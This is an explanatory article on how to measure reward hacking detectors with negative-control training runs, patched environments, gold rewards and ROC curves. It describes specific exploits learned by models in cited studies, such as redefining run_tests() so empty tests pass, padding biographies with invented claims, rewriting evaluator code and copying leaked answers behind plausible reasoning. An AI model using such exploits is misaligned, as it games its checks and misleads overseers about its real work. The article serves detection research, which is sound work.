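# Negative-control runs and ROC curves for reward hacking detectors

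## What control runs and ROC curves measure

Reward hacking means earning high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward calculation, without doing the intended task. It arises in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a language model writes answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A reward hacking detector is any rule that turns the model's outputs, internal activations or training statistics into a score for this behavior. Users of a detector need to know how much hacking it catches and how often it raises false alarms. A negative-control run is a training run in which hacking cannot occur or cannot increase reward, so every alarm in it is false. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of hacking that the detector catches against its rate of false alarms.

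### A reinforcement learning run and its two rewards

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open language model, on math problems with integer answers. At each of 300 steps, the model being trained (the "policy") wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems. A second language model, the judge, compared every answer with a reference and accepted or rejected it. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces it. An accepted answer has an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one of the eight accepted, but about 0.9 if four are accepted. A single accepted trick is therefore strongly reinforced on a hard problem, where few answers are accepted. In the study's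 main runs, hacking took hold only on hard problems.

The judge's verdict is the proxy reward, the reward that training uses. Lyu and colleagues also kept a gold reward, a more trusted measure of the intended task. It came from a rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, that compared the final boxed answer with the reference. The two rewards can disagree badly. For example, one judge accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer on 63% of problems. That weakness is a loophole, and each "{" that the policy submits for reward is an exploit.

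Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately built a gap between the proxy and clean rewards so they could observe it. Their proxy reward was a clean judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to produce the feature, and the proxy reward kept rising while the clean reward fell or leveled off. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, their model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training on the clean reward alone, and 23.7 after training with the self-praise bonus.

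### What a detector can read

The simplest detectors read finished text. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave off-the-shelf language models a task and a response, sometimes with a long record of tool use, and asked for the probability, from 0 to 100, that the response was a hack. Some hacks in their collection are easy to recognize, such as a program that replaces its own verification function with one that always passes. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a similar judge, prompted to score what a response does from 0 to 10 and to discount the comments and justifications inside it.

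Many models also write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that monitoring this reasoning can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone, but it is not always enough. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on math problems where the correct answer was disguised as a problem ID, and the models learned to copy it while writing a plausible derivation. Their detector, TRACE, cuts the chain of thought short at several points, forces an answer at each, and measures how early that answer earns the reward, which for a copied answer is almost from the start.

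Detectors can also use activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) had a separate model write examples of hacking and of honest work. They fed these examples through a coding model that effectively never hacked and trained a small network on the resulting activations. They then applied that network, unchanged, to a later version of the coding model that hacked frequently.

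Finally, a detector can track training metrics such as average reward, response length or policy drift, which is how far training has moved the model's output distribution from its starting point. Researchers often measure drift by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Wang, Joshi and colleagues plotted KL divergence and reasoning length for a hacking model and for a model trained without the loophole, and the curves moved in much the same way. Someone who saw only the hacking model's curves could easily have mistaken the rise in KL divergence, which came from training itself, for a symptom of hacking.

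### Why hackable runs alone are not enough

A hackable run is a training run in which the loophole is present and rewarded. Suppose that the policy learns to hack in ten such runs and a detector flags eight of them. Its true positive rate (TPR), the share of hacking cases that it flags, is 8/10. A rule that flagged every run would have a TPR of 10/10. The detector's false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-hacking cases that it flags, is undefined because there are no non-hacking runs.

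Wang, Hao and colleagues tested eight detectors on the six runs in which the policy hacked, and used each to find the step at which hacking began. Six of the detectors raised an alarm in every run, a run-level TPR of 6/6. The other two, which judged samples of reasoning at fixed intervals, missed three runs each, a TPR of 3/6. The evaluation did not include the training on the clean reward alone or the two runs in which the policy never discovered the bonus, so it gives no run-level FPR.

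The steps before hacking begins in a hackable run contain no hacking, so a detector that flags them has raised a false alarm. In one run, a reasoning monitor placed the onset of hacking at step 332, but the reference onset was step 478. But early and late steps differ in everything that training changes, so even a step counter, which can't detect hacking, would separate them perfectly.

### The negative control

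Laboratory scientists deal with this kind of problem by repeating an experiment with the key ingredient left out or neutralized. Any effect that remains must come from something else. Marc Lipsitch, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Ted Cohen popularized the term "negative control" for the same idea in epidemiology in 2010. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), their definition requires a negative control to have no causal link to the exposure or outcome under study and to share the sources of bias. For example, medical records might show that vaccinated people die less often of influenza. If the same people also break fewer bones, the vaccine is very unlikely to be the reason. They probably take better care of themselves, which may also explain some of the apparent benefit against influenza.

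A control run for a reward hacking detector removes the loophole, or the reward for using it, and keeps everything else that might affect the detector's score the same, such as the starting model, the kind of task, the algorithm and the number of steps. Matching these conditions matters as much as removing the loophole. An untrained model, for example, does not hack, but it has not drifted either, so a detector based on KL divergence would not flag it and would look flawless. Any difference between hackable and control runs, other than hacking, that affects the score is a confound and can make a detector look more accurate than it is.

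Epidemiologists mostly use negative controls to detect or correct bias in a study, whereas in detector research the control runs enter the result directly, as the denominator of the FPR. One caution from epidemiology also applies to detectors. *Negative controls*, an article on the method's caveats, points out that a null finding can result from opposing biases that hide one another. Similarly, a detector may fail to flag control runs because two confounds push its score in opposite directions.

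A control run should also be designed so that hacking cannot occur or cannot be rewarded. Lyu and colleagues found that their policy almost never produced the strings that fooled the judges, so they planted the strings in an earlier round of fine-tuning. Three comparison runs without the planted strings showed no exploitation in 300 steps, but the design did not guarantee this result, because the judge would still have rewarded an exploit.

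### From scores to a ROC curve

Most detectors give a number, and a threshold turns the number into an alarm. Counting the four possible results gives the two rates:

TPR = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

FPR = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)

The true positive rate (TPR) is calculated only from positive cases and the false positive rate (FPR) only from negative cases, so, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes, neither depends on the ratio of positives to negatives. A researcher can add control runs to estimate the FPR more precisely without changing what it measures.

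A constructed example shows the arithmetic. Five hackable runs, all of which did hack, receive detector scores of 9, 8, 6, 5 and 3. Five control runs receive 7, 4, 2, 2 and 1. With an alarm for any score above 4.5, the detector flags four of the hackable runs and one control run, so the TPR is 4/5 and the FPR is 1/5. Other thresholds give other pairs:

| Alarm if score is above | Hackable runs flagged | Control runs flagged | TPR | FPR |
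|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 6.5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4.5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3.5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves. Here it is a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right. The area under it, the AUROC, is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.84.

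Counting pairs gives the same number. Of the 25 ways to pair a hackable run with a control run, 21 give the hackable run the higher score. The control run at 7 scores above the hackable runs at 6, 5 and 3, and the control run at 4 scores above the one at 3. All other pairs are in the right order, and 21/25 is 0.84. When the threshold drops past a score *t*, the curve moves right by the share of control cases at *t*, and its height there is the chance that a hacking case scores above *t*. Adding up height times width over all values of *t* gives the area under the curve, which is therefore the chance that a random hacking case outscores a random control case, with ties counting half. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) writes out the proof for continuous scores. Statisticians call the pair count the Wilcoxon U-statistic, and *Bayes' theorem,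 the ROC diagram and reference values* credits the equivalence to a 1982 article by Hanley and McNeil. Without control cases there are no pairs, and the estimate becomes 0/0, as *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) notes for any sample that is all positive or all negative.

An AUROC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, and random guessing achieves 0.5. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that a monitor can't beat random guessing if it sees only the training record and has no independent evidence about which answers are correct. Suppose that, with the same policy and verifier, every accepted answer is right in one case and some accepted answers are hacks in another. The verifier gives the same feedback in both cases, so the record has the same distribution, and the monitor's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.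 To do better, a detector needs knowledge from outside the record, such as a gold reward or an idea of what exploits look like.

*Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) stresses that AUROC leaves the choice of threshold open. A poor threshold can cause many errors even when a detector ranks responses fairly well. Quan and colleagues applied the same threshold, a probability of 0.5, to all their detectors. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had an AUROC of 0.960 and flagged 2.2% of the clean responses. GPT-5 Nano had a weaker but still useful AUROC of 0.817, but it flagged 35% of the clean responses because its scores were generally high.

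Two detectors with the same AUROC can also differ in how many hacks they catch at a low FPR. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.947 for a simple classifier on agents' transcripts, nearly equal to that of a much more expensive language-model judge. But at an FPR of 5%, the classifier caught 83% of the hacks, 21 percentage points more than the judge. The two were scored on slightly different negatives, so the size of that lead is uncertain. It is still sensible to report the TPR at a fixed low FPR, since few people would run a monitor at a high one.

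### Tokens, responses, checkpoints and runs

In the example above, each run was one case. A case can also be a token (a word or piece of a word), a response, or a checkpoint (the policy at one step of training). An FPR means little unless the reader knows which kind of case it is based on.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu evaluated their detector on both individual tokens and whole responses. It separated hacking tokens from the rest with an AUROC of 0.995, excluding passages in which the model only considered a hack. They flagged a whole response if at least 20 tokens scored above 0.7. On 553 responses, this rule caught every hacked one and raised 14 false alarms. Ten of those 14 contained reasoning that a language-model judge had marked as related to hacking. In one, the model committed to an exploit, but its output ended before it submitted any code. This counted as a false positive because the response-level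 label covered only the final answer, although the alarm was arguably justified.

Lyu and colleagues labeled individual responses first, then used those labels to classify runs. They counted a response as an exploit if it matched a known pattern, the gold checker marked it wrong and the judge approved it. Every ten steps, they sampled 200 responses and computed the share that were exploits of each pattern. They counted a run as exploited once that share was at least five percentage points above its starting value at two consecutive evaluations.

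A detector with a low false positive rate (FPR) per checkpoint can still have a high FPR per run. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of checkpoints that don't reward hack, and a run has 30 such checkpoints with independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in the run is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Requiring two consecutive alarms reduces that chance to about 1%. Real checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the true figures would differ.

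A large number of responses also cannot replace multiple runs. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that the step at which hacking becomes dominant varies substantially between repeated runs, so a thousand responses from one run may provide little information about the next. The uncertainty of the ROC curve therefore also depends on whether the detector classifies responses or runs.

Researchers have three main ways to obtain non-hacking cases. They can close the known loophole and train in the patched environment, as Wang, Joshi and colleagues did for their non-hacking models. They can train on a gold reward, under which an exploit earns nothing. They can also get non-hacking cases from the same model that produces the hacks, either by mixing exploit-free tasks into a hackable run or by testing the trained policy on such tasks.

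## Patched environments as control runs

Training in a patched environment, where the known loophole is closed, is the most direct kind of control run because the model practices the same tasks for the same number of steps but gains nothing from the exploit. However, a patch often introduces its own confounds.

### The run_tests() loophole

Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda built a well-documented example for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. A response earns 0.5 points if its code compiles and another 3.0 if the code passes all the unit tests, which are small checks of the program's output. The prompt mentions in passing that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()". If the response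 defines its own function with that name, it replaces the grader's version, and the grader runs whatever tests the model wrote. Even an empty function passes, so the model can earn all 3.5 points for code that does not solve the problem.

Deng and colleagues study an environment with the same loophole and write its reward in one line, where 1(...) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise:

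r = 0.5 × 1(compiles) + 3 × 1(passes the reference tests or passes the loophole check)

A patch deletes the last condition:

r = 0.5 × 1(compiles) + 3 × 1(passes the reference tests)

A correct solution earns 3.5 points under both rules. An exploit drops from 3.5 points to 0.5, the same as any other wrong program that compiles.

### Building the control run

The procedure has six steps:

1. State the loophole as a rule that a program can check. Here, a response is an exploit if it defines run_tests(), passes its own version and fails the reference tests.
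2. Close the loophole with the smallest change that makes the exploit worthless.
3. Keep everything else fixed: the starting model, the order of the training data, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), the number of steps and the text of the prompts.
4. Pair the runs by random seed, so that every hackable run has a control run with the same seed.
5. Train both runs of each pair to the planned last step, and save checkpoints at the same points.
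6. Attack the patched environment to see whether the exploit still pays.

The rule in step 1 has to cover borderline responses, because these appear in both kinds of run. Wong, Engels and Nanda sort responses into five classes: exploits, correct answers, wrong answers, failed attempts to overwrite the tests, and correct solutions that overwrite the tests anyway. In a patched run, redefining run_tests() earns no reward, so a response that does this counts as a non-hacking case.

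Pairing runs by seed matters most when the patch changes only the grader. In the LeetCode environment, the seed sets the order of the problems and initializes the random number generators. If the hardware reproduces its arithmetic exactly, two runs with the same seed and prompts would produce the same responses until an exploit first earns different rewards. Any later difference between the runs results from that difference in reward. If the prompts differ, the runs can diverge from the first response for reasons unrelated to hacking.

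A quick version of step 6 is worth doing before training. Each LeetCode run took about 8 to 12 hours of computing on an H200, a data-center chip, so ten control runs would take roughly 80 to 120 chip-hours. Replaying saved exploits through the patched grader takes far less computing. Each exploit should earn 0.5 points, and the reference solutions should still earn 3.5. After training, researchers can run the finished hacking policy in the patched environment and compare its reward with the control policy's. They can also begin a fuller audit for leftover loopholes by having an agent search for new ways around the patch.

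### Where to apply the patch

A researcher can usually close the same loophole in several places:

| Place of the patch | Example | Same in both runs | Different between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | Run reference tests that submitted code cannot redefine | Prompts, files and tools | Reward for exploits |
| Files | Grade the submission against a protected copy of the tests | Prompts and the intended tests | Possibly what the model can read or edit |
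| Hint | Delete the sentence that points to the loophole | The grader, including its flaw | The prompts |
| Credit | Keep the grader but give exploits little or no reward | Prompts and files | Reward, as far as the new rule separates exploits from honest work |

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compares two sets of training runs that differed only in the grader. Both sets trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 programming tasks for 400 steps, with identical prompts, seeds and settings. One set rewarded the model for passing each task's original tests, about three per task, which let some wrong programs through. The other set required it to pass about a hundred automatically generated tests instead. Over five seeds, the original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. On held-out tasks, the runs with the stronger tests finished only 0.20 points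 ahead (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74).

Even this was more than a minimal patch, because Zhang replaced the original tests instead of adding to them. The two sets shared no tests for 313 of the 378 tasks in the full collection, so a program could pass the new tests and fail an old one. Requiring programs to pass both sets would have guaranteed that the control grader accepted nothing that the weak grader rejected. The comparison also offers few clear cases of learned hacking, which limits the control run's use for a ROC curve. The share of wrong programs that earned reward did not grow during training, and Zhang concludes that the model was repeating errors it already made before training.

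*When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026) uses a coding environment in which a model can rewrite the evaluator's code so that its answers pass. Grading with a fresh copy of the evaluator closes this loophole. The model can still edit its own copy and see its code pass, but the edit has no effect on the reward. Making the evaluator file read-only would also close the loophole, but a model that tried to edit the file would see an error message, which might affect its later output. With a fresh copy, the control run may contain failed exploits. An alarm on one of them counts as a false alarm, although someone running a monitor might well want to see it.

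Deleting a hint from the prompt is easy, but it is the weakest patch. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks. Removing such a request could therefore greatly reduce hacking, but the loophole would stay open and training would still reward any exploit the model found. The change also affects every prompt, so a detector that reads the prompt, or activations that depend on it, could tell patched runs from unpatched ones before the model wrote anything.

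In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether learning to hack makes a model misbehave more widely, for example by blackmailing someone in a simulated office. Their hackable environment gives Llama-3.3-70B hints about several exploits, such as ending the program before any test runs. They trained their non-hacking controls in a version with all the vulnerabilities patched, with five runs per condition in the main setting. Misbehavior rose as the model learned to hack, but not in runs that never learned to hack. Without those runs, the rise could have been explained as a side effect of reinforcement learning in general.

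### When the patch changes only the credit

The other two environments of Wong, Engels and Nanda show how patching the reward differs from patching the prompt. In their medical chat environment, a response earns 1.0 if it agrees with a physician's reference answer. A wrong response earns 0.5 if it agrees with the patient's leading question, such as whether smoking strengthens the gums. The researchers add these questions only when the loophole is active, so the control prompts differ from the loophole prompts. Keeping the questions and setting the 0.5 to zero would have made the prompts identical. The control model could still have flattered the patient, and the run would have measured how often a detector flags flattery that earns no reward.

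In the biography environment, the prompts are the same in both kinds of run. The model writes a paragraph about a famous person and earns the sum of three scores between 0 and 1, minus a penalty for very simple text. The detail score is the number of factual claims divided by 15, with a maximum of 1. The correctness score is the share of claims that the person's Wikipedia article supports, and the quality score comes from a language-model judge. The hackable version counts detail twice. Averages over ten seeds, after 200 steps, show what this does:

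| | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| After control runs | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| After hackable runs | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |

The hackable runs learned to pad biographies with invented dates, places and awards, while the control runs became more accurate. But the patch did not make padding worthless. Suppose that a biography has *n* claims, fewer than 15, and that a share *c* of them is correct. One more false claim raises the detail score by 1/15 and lowers the correctness score by *c*/(*n* + 1). If *w* is the weight on detail, and the other scores stay the same, the reward changes by

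*w*/15 − *c*/(*n* + 1)

Before training, *c* averages 0.23 and *n* averages about 4.5. At these values, a false claim gains about 0.025 points even in the control environment, where *w* is 1. At the averages after the control runs, the same claim loses about 0.008 points. It would gain about 0.06 points if *w* were 2, as in the hackable environment.

The finished hacking policy would slightly outscore the finished control policy even under the control reward. It scores 1.46, while the control policy's three scores add up to 1.40 before the penalty, which can only lower the total. The ten control seeds vary too little for any of them to have ended up padding like the hackable runs, but the reward didn't rule it out. Step 6 should catch this kind of problem. A cleaner patch would give no detail credit for claims that fail the Wikipedia check.

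### Grading safeguards in the Beam report

Large developers patch environments to protect their training, not to create control runs, but their methods show what a careful patch involves. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training an open-weight model on nearly one million tasks selected from several million. In the software engineering tasks, the model edits a code repository and submits its changes. The system applies those changes in a separate environment and runs the tests there, so nothing else the model altered in its workspace can affect the grader.

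The company also removed later commits (saved versions of the code) from each repository's history so that a model could not look up the solution there. For tasks in which the model must rebuild a deleted feature, the company scanned for surviving copies of the deleted code. Guards in the grader reject unauthorized changes to the settings that select which tests run. A language-model judge examines submissions that pass, and those it classifies as successful hacks earn zero.

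Reflection AI tests its graders before training. In its terminal tasks, where the model works by typing commands, a reference solution must earn full reward in all five attempts, and a script that does nothing must earn zero in all five. The company then gives an adversarial agent a catalog of known hacks and tells it to win full reward with a wrong or incomplete solution. It discards every task on which the agent succeeds. In its early synthetic terminal tasks, the grader ran in the same environment as the model. This setup generally did not withstand reward hacking, and the company switched to separate environments.

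Some of these measures need changes before they suit a control run. Repairing hackable tasks keeps the same mix of problems in both runs, while discarding them from the control run alone does not. When the judge withholds reward, training steers the control policy away from whatever the judge flags, including honest work flagged by mistake. The measured false positive rate would then be too low for that judge, and probably for similar ones. Separate grading and a cleaned history are safer because they do not depend on any detector's output.

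### Hacking rates with and without the loophole

Results for the LeetCode environment come from several versions of the work, and numbers from different versions are not comparable. The environment first appeared in a December 2025 blog post, with 200 training steps and three seeds per condition. A later version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, added the medical environment. The November 2026 paper covers all three environments and uses ten seeds per condition, with 400 steps for the coding and medical tasks.

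In the December 2025 version, every hackable run learned to hack, usually within 80 to 100 steps. On test problems with the loophole open, the trained models hacked in about 79% of responses. In another 14%, they solved the problem but overwrote the tests anyway. Models from the no-loophole runs hacked in about 0% of responses. Before training, the model hacked or tried to in 0.09% of responses. With 256 responses per step, that is about one every four or five steps, which is rare but frequent enough for training to reinforce easily.

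The November 2026 paper counts a run as hacking once exploits outnumber correct responses. By that measure, all ten hackable runs on the standard set of 992 problems hacked. The paper also tests the models on 238 other problems with the loophole disabled, to measure how much programming they had learned. The no-loophole runs finished far above the starting model, which solved roughly 12%, while hackable runs in which a judge penalized suspected exploits averaged only 12.7%. In hackable runs without a penalty, performance fell once the model discovered the exploit, and it fell further when the training problems were harder.

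Problem difficulty also affects how many hackable runs are usable. When Wong, Engels and Nanda trained on an easier set of problems, only 60% of the hackable runs hacked, and those that did started hacking about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the training to 800 steps barely changed the hacking rates. The remaining 40% contain too little hacking to serve as positive runs, and they are also poor control runs because the loophole was open throughout and any exploit would have earned full reward.

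The LeetCode comparison has one weakness as a test of detectors. The no-loophole prompts leave out the phrase about run_tests(), so the patch changes the hint as well as the reward. Remarks about the run_tests() function, for example that it was optional or only a placeholder, appeared in 37.4% of hacked responses and 0.5% of responses from the no-loophole runs. The difference in prompts would account for much of the apparent success of a detector that simply searched for the function's name. Keeping the phrase and protecting the real test function would be a harder and fairer test, because the control model might then write harmless versions of run_tests().

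The responses also differed in style, with about 90% of hacked responses beginning directly with code, compared with about 50% of control responses. Because the prompts differed, these figures cannot show whether hacking or the missing phrase caused the difference.

### What a patch changes besides hacking

Even a patch that leaves every prompt and file alone changes training, most obviously by lowering the attainable reward. In the hackable LeetCode environment, a policy can earn 3.5 points on every problem. In the patched one, a policy that solves 20% of problems and always writes code that compiles averages 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1 points. A detector that flags steep rises in reward will therefore pass these control runs easily, but it may raise false alarms when honest training goes well. During Beam's training, for example, the share of competitive programming problems it reliably solved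 rose from roughly 10% to roughly 70%. A control run with problems that the model can learn to solve would test such a detector better.

In some environments a patch has to correct the tests as well as block the exploits, because otherwise it could remove almost all attainable reward. Jose and Stastny built their hackable tasks from 103 coding problems whose tests they had made incorrect, so a correct program fails. If a researcher blocked the exploits but left the tests wrong, hardly anything the model wrote could pass. Training would then barely change the policy, and even a detector that responds to any effect of training would raise no false alarms.

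The share of prompts that give a learning signal changes too. Under GRPO, a group of responses to one prompt teaches the model nothing about the task if all of them earn the same reward. If each of *G* responses earns the reward with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*

If a model solves a hard problem 2% of the time and we ignore the small reward for compiling, about 28% of groups give a signal in the patched environment, with 16 responses per group as in the LeetCode runs. If the hackable model also exploits the loophole in 10% of its responses, regardless of whether the code is correct, its success rate rises to 11.8% and about 87% of groups give a signal. Once it exploits the loophole in 99% of responses, nearly all of them succeed and the share of groups that give a signal falls to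 about 15%. In the hackable run, the model therefore learns quickly while hacking spreads and slowly afterward, whereas the control run changes only as the model gets better at programming. Policy drift is likely to follow the same pattern, even though both runs have the same number of steps.

Two runs with the same number of steps can differ in how much useful training they contain. Wong, Engels and Nanda chose run lengths by observing when training had converged, and stopped the biography runs at 200 steps partly because hacking appeared much earlier there. If a control run stops when the hackable run converges, it may still be improving, so the last checkpoints would pair a partly trained policy with a finished one. Saving checkpoints throughout both runs lets a researcher compare them at other points, such as at equal policy drift.

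Control runs can also go wrong without any hacking. Wong, Engels and Nanda tried a version of the LeetCode reward that gave partial credit for each test passed. Two runs with this reward broke down, one with the loophole and one without it. In both, responses suddenly grew longer until all reached the length limit. A detector based on response length would probably have flagged both runs. Without the control run, a researcher could easily have blamed the loophole for the breakdown.

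## Control runs trained on a gold reward

A control run can also keep the hackable tasks unchanged and replace the proxy reward with a gold reward. This removes the incentive for any exploit that the gold measure scores as a failure, including exploits nobody has thought of, whereas closing a loophole stops only the exploits that the researcher knows about. The control is only as good as the gold measure, because an exploit that the measure wrongly scores as a success is still rewarded.

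### The gold reward model of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Gold rewards were first used in this research for measurement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied policies trained on a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the gold reward in place of people. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained policies on the smaller models and scored the results with the large one.

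The proxy score kept rising during training, but the gold score rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score in reinforcement learning closely followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The derivative, α − β log *d* − β, is zero at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score peaks. The score returns to its starting value at *d* = e^(α/β), which is e times as far out, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues call the decline overoptimization.

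"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a gold model to measure overoptimization, not to train policies. A policy trained directly on the gold model would add a control. Its behavior would also drift from its starting point, so it would show how a detector reacts to a policy that has moved far without exploiting the proxy's errors. It would also provide a better baseline for the gold score. Before its gold score peaks, a policy trained on the proxy looks healthy because it scores higher than it did at the start, but it may already score well below a policy trained on the gold reward.

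Such a control would be free of reward hacking only within the synthetic setup. The 6-billion-parameter gold model came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, where it served as a proxy for human judgment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. A policy trained on the gold model could exploit that mismatch, and the experiment would not detect it.

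### Runs trained directly on the gold reward

*Countdown-Code* is an environment with an exact gold reward that takes little compute. The model must combine a few integers to reach a target, then submit a solution file and a copy of the test file. The proxy reward runs the solution against the submitted tests, which the model may have altered, and the gold reward runs it against the original tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) explains that ordinary math tasks are unsuitable because checking the final answer leaves almost no gap between the proxy and the true objective.

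Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the proxy reward and, separately, on the gold reward. Both runs started from a model fine-tuned on example solutions, 10% of which hacked the tests. By the end of training, the proxy-trained policies hacked more than 96% of the time, however strong the KL divergence penalty was. The researchers' own method for preventing hacking raised accuracy from 20% to 60%, and the gold-trained policy finished slightly ahead of it.

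Damani and colleagues define the hacking rate as the average of the proxy reward minus the gold reward. This works for a policy that hacks constantly, but it can mislabel a control run. A response that solves the puzzle but breaks the test file earns 0 from the proxy and 1 from the gold reward, so it cancels out one successful hack in the average. Training on the gold reward doesn't discourage such responses, because the gold reward ignores the submitted test file. *Countdown-Code* avoids the cancellation by counting the responses that earn 1 from the proxy and 0 from the gold reward.

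A gold measure also has to penalize exploits, not just remove them from the data. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* describes an experiment that used ground-truth labels to discard every hacked response from training. Hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. Correct solutions that also overwrote the tests continued to earn reward, so the policy learned to overwrite tests. A gold reward would also credit those solutions, but it would give incorrect solutions zero. Under GRPO, a response that scores zero alongside successful ones gets a negative advantage, whereas a discarded response has no effect on the policy.

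*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) trains an agent on the true reward in grid worlds and simulated robots, with the same initial weights, settings and stored experience as the agents that can hack, and ten seeds for each. It also includes a frozen agent that learns nothing further, but that agent is a poor control for the same reason an untrained model is.

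*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared gold-trained runs with runs trained on several flawed rewards. In the task, an access rule allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, and the model explains the decision by citing the features behind it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can find every minimal set of features that settles a decision. The gold reward is the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (the share of a minimal set that the explanation covers), minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

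One proxy, the sufficiency reward, checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision. Late in training, a policy cited eight features where three mattered. If the eight included those three, the proxy would give full marks. Precision would be 3/8 and recall 1, so the gold F1 would be only 0.55. A second proxy rewards recall alone and invites the same padding. A third, the coarse reward, can't distinguish between certain related features. Every run lasted 150 steps and started from a model with a true reward of 0.731:

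| Training reward | True reward at the end | Features cited, start → end | Words, start → end | Steps without a learning signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, seed 11 | 0.838 | 5.3 → 3.9 | 65 → 54 | 11 |
| Gold, seed 12 | 0.905 | 4.0 → 3.8 | 67 → 50 | 24 |
| Sufficiency, seed 11 | 0.667 | 6.0 → 7.5 | 65 → 57 | 68 |
| Sufficiency, seed 12 | 0.639 | 5.1 → 8.6 | 68 → 58 | 51 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 | 70 → 60 | 75 |
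| Coarse, seed 12 | 0.806 | 4.0 → 5.4 | 64 → 47 | 12 |

Explanations became shorter in all six runs, including the gold controls, so the shortening is not a symptom of hacking. The number of cited features is more informative, since it fell in both gold controls and rose in all three hacked runs. But it also rose in the coarse run, where the true reward improved, and by slightly more than in the hacked recall-only run (1.4 compared with 1.3). Without the coarse run, a researcher might have concluded that any increase in citations means hacking. The final number of citations does separate the hacked runs from the others.

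Comparison with the gold controls also gives an estimate of how much a flawed reward lowers the final result. The coarse run improved on its starting value of 0.731 but ended 0.065 below the average of the two gold controls. Those two controls differ by 0.067, so a gap of that size could come from the choice of seed.

### Gold labels without gold training

Lyu and colleagues used their gold checker only to label responses. The reward in each of their 36 main runs came from one of seven language-model judges. When they checked 200 of the labels by hand, 195 were right. The checker had marked the other five responses wrong because the policy gave the correct answer without putting it in the required box.

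The researchers planted 14 hacking patterns in the fine-tuning data, each at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and rotated these shares across three seeds. Their threshold for exploitation was a sustained rise of five percentage points, which is at least ten extra exploits among 200 outputs. Because they measured the rise from the start of training, a judge's initial errors did not count as learned hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* instead defines reward hacking as a rise in the proxy reward and a fall in the true reward between two checkpoints. By that definition, a policy can produce exploits from the beginning without counting as reward hacking, as long as its correctness keeps improving.

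Lyu and colleagues found exploitation in 12 of the 36 runs, all on hard problems:

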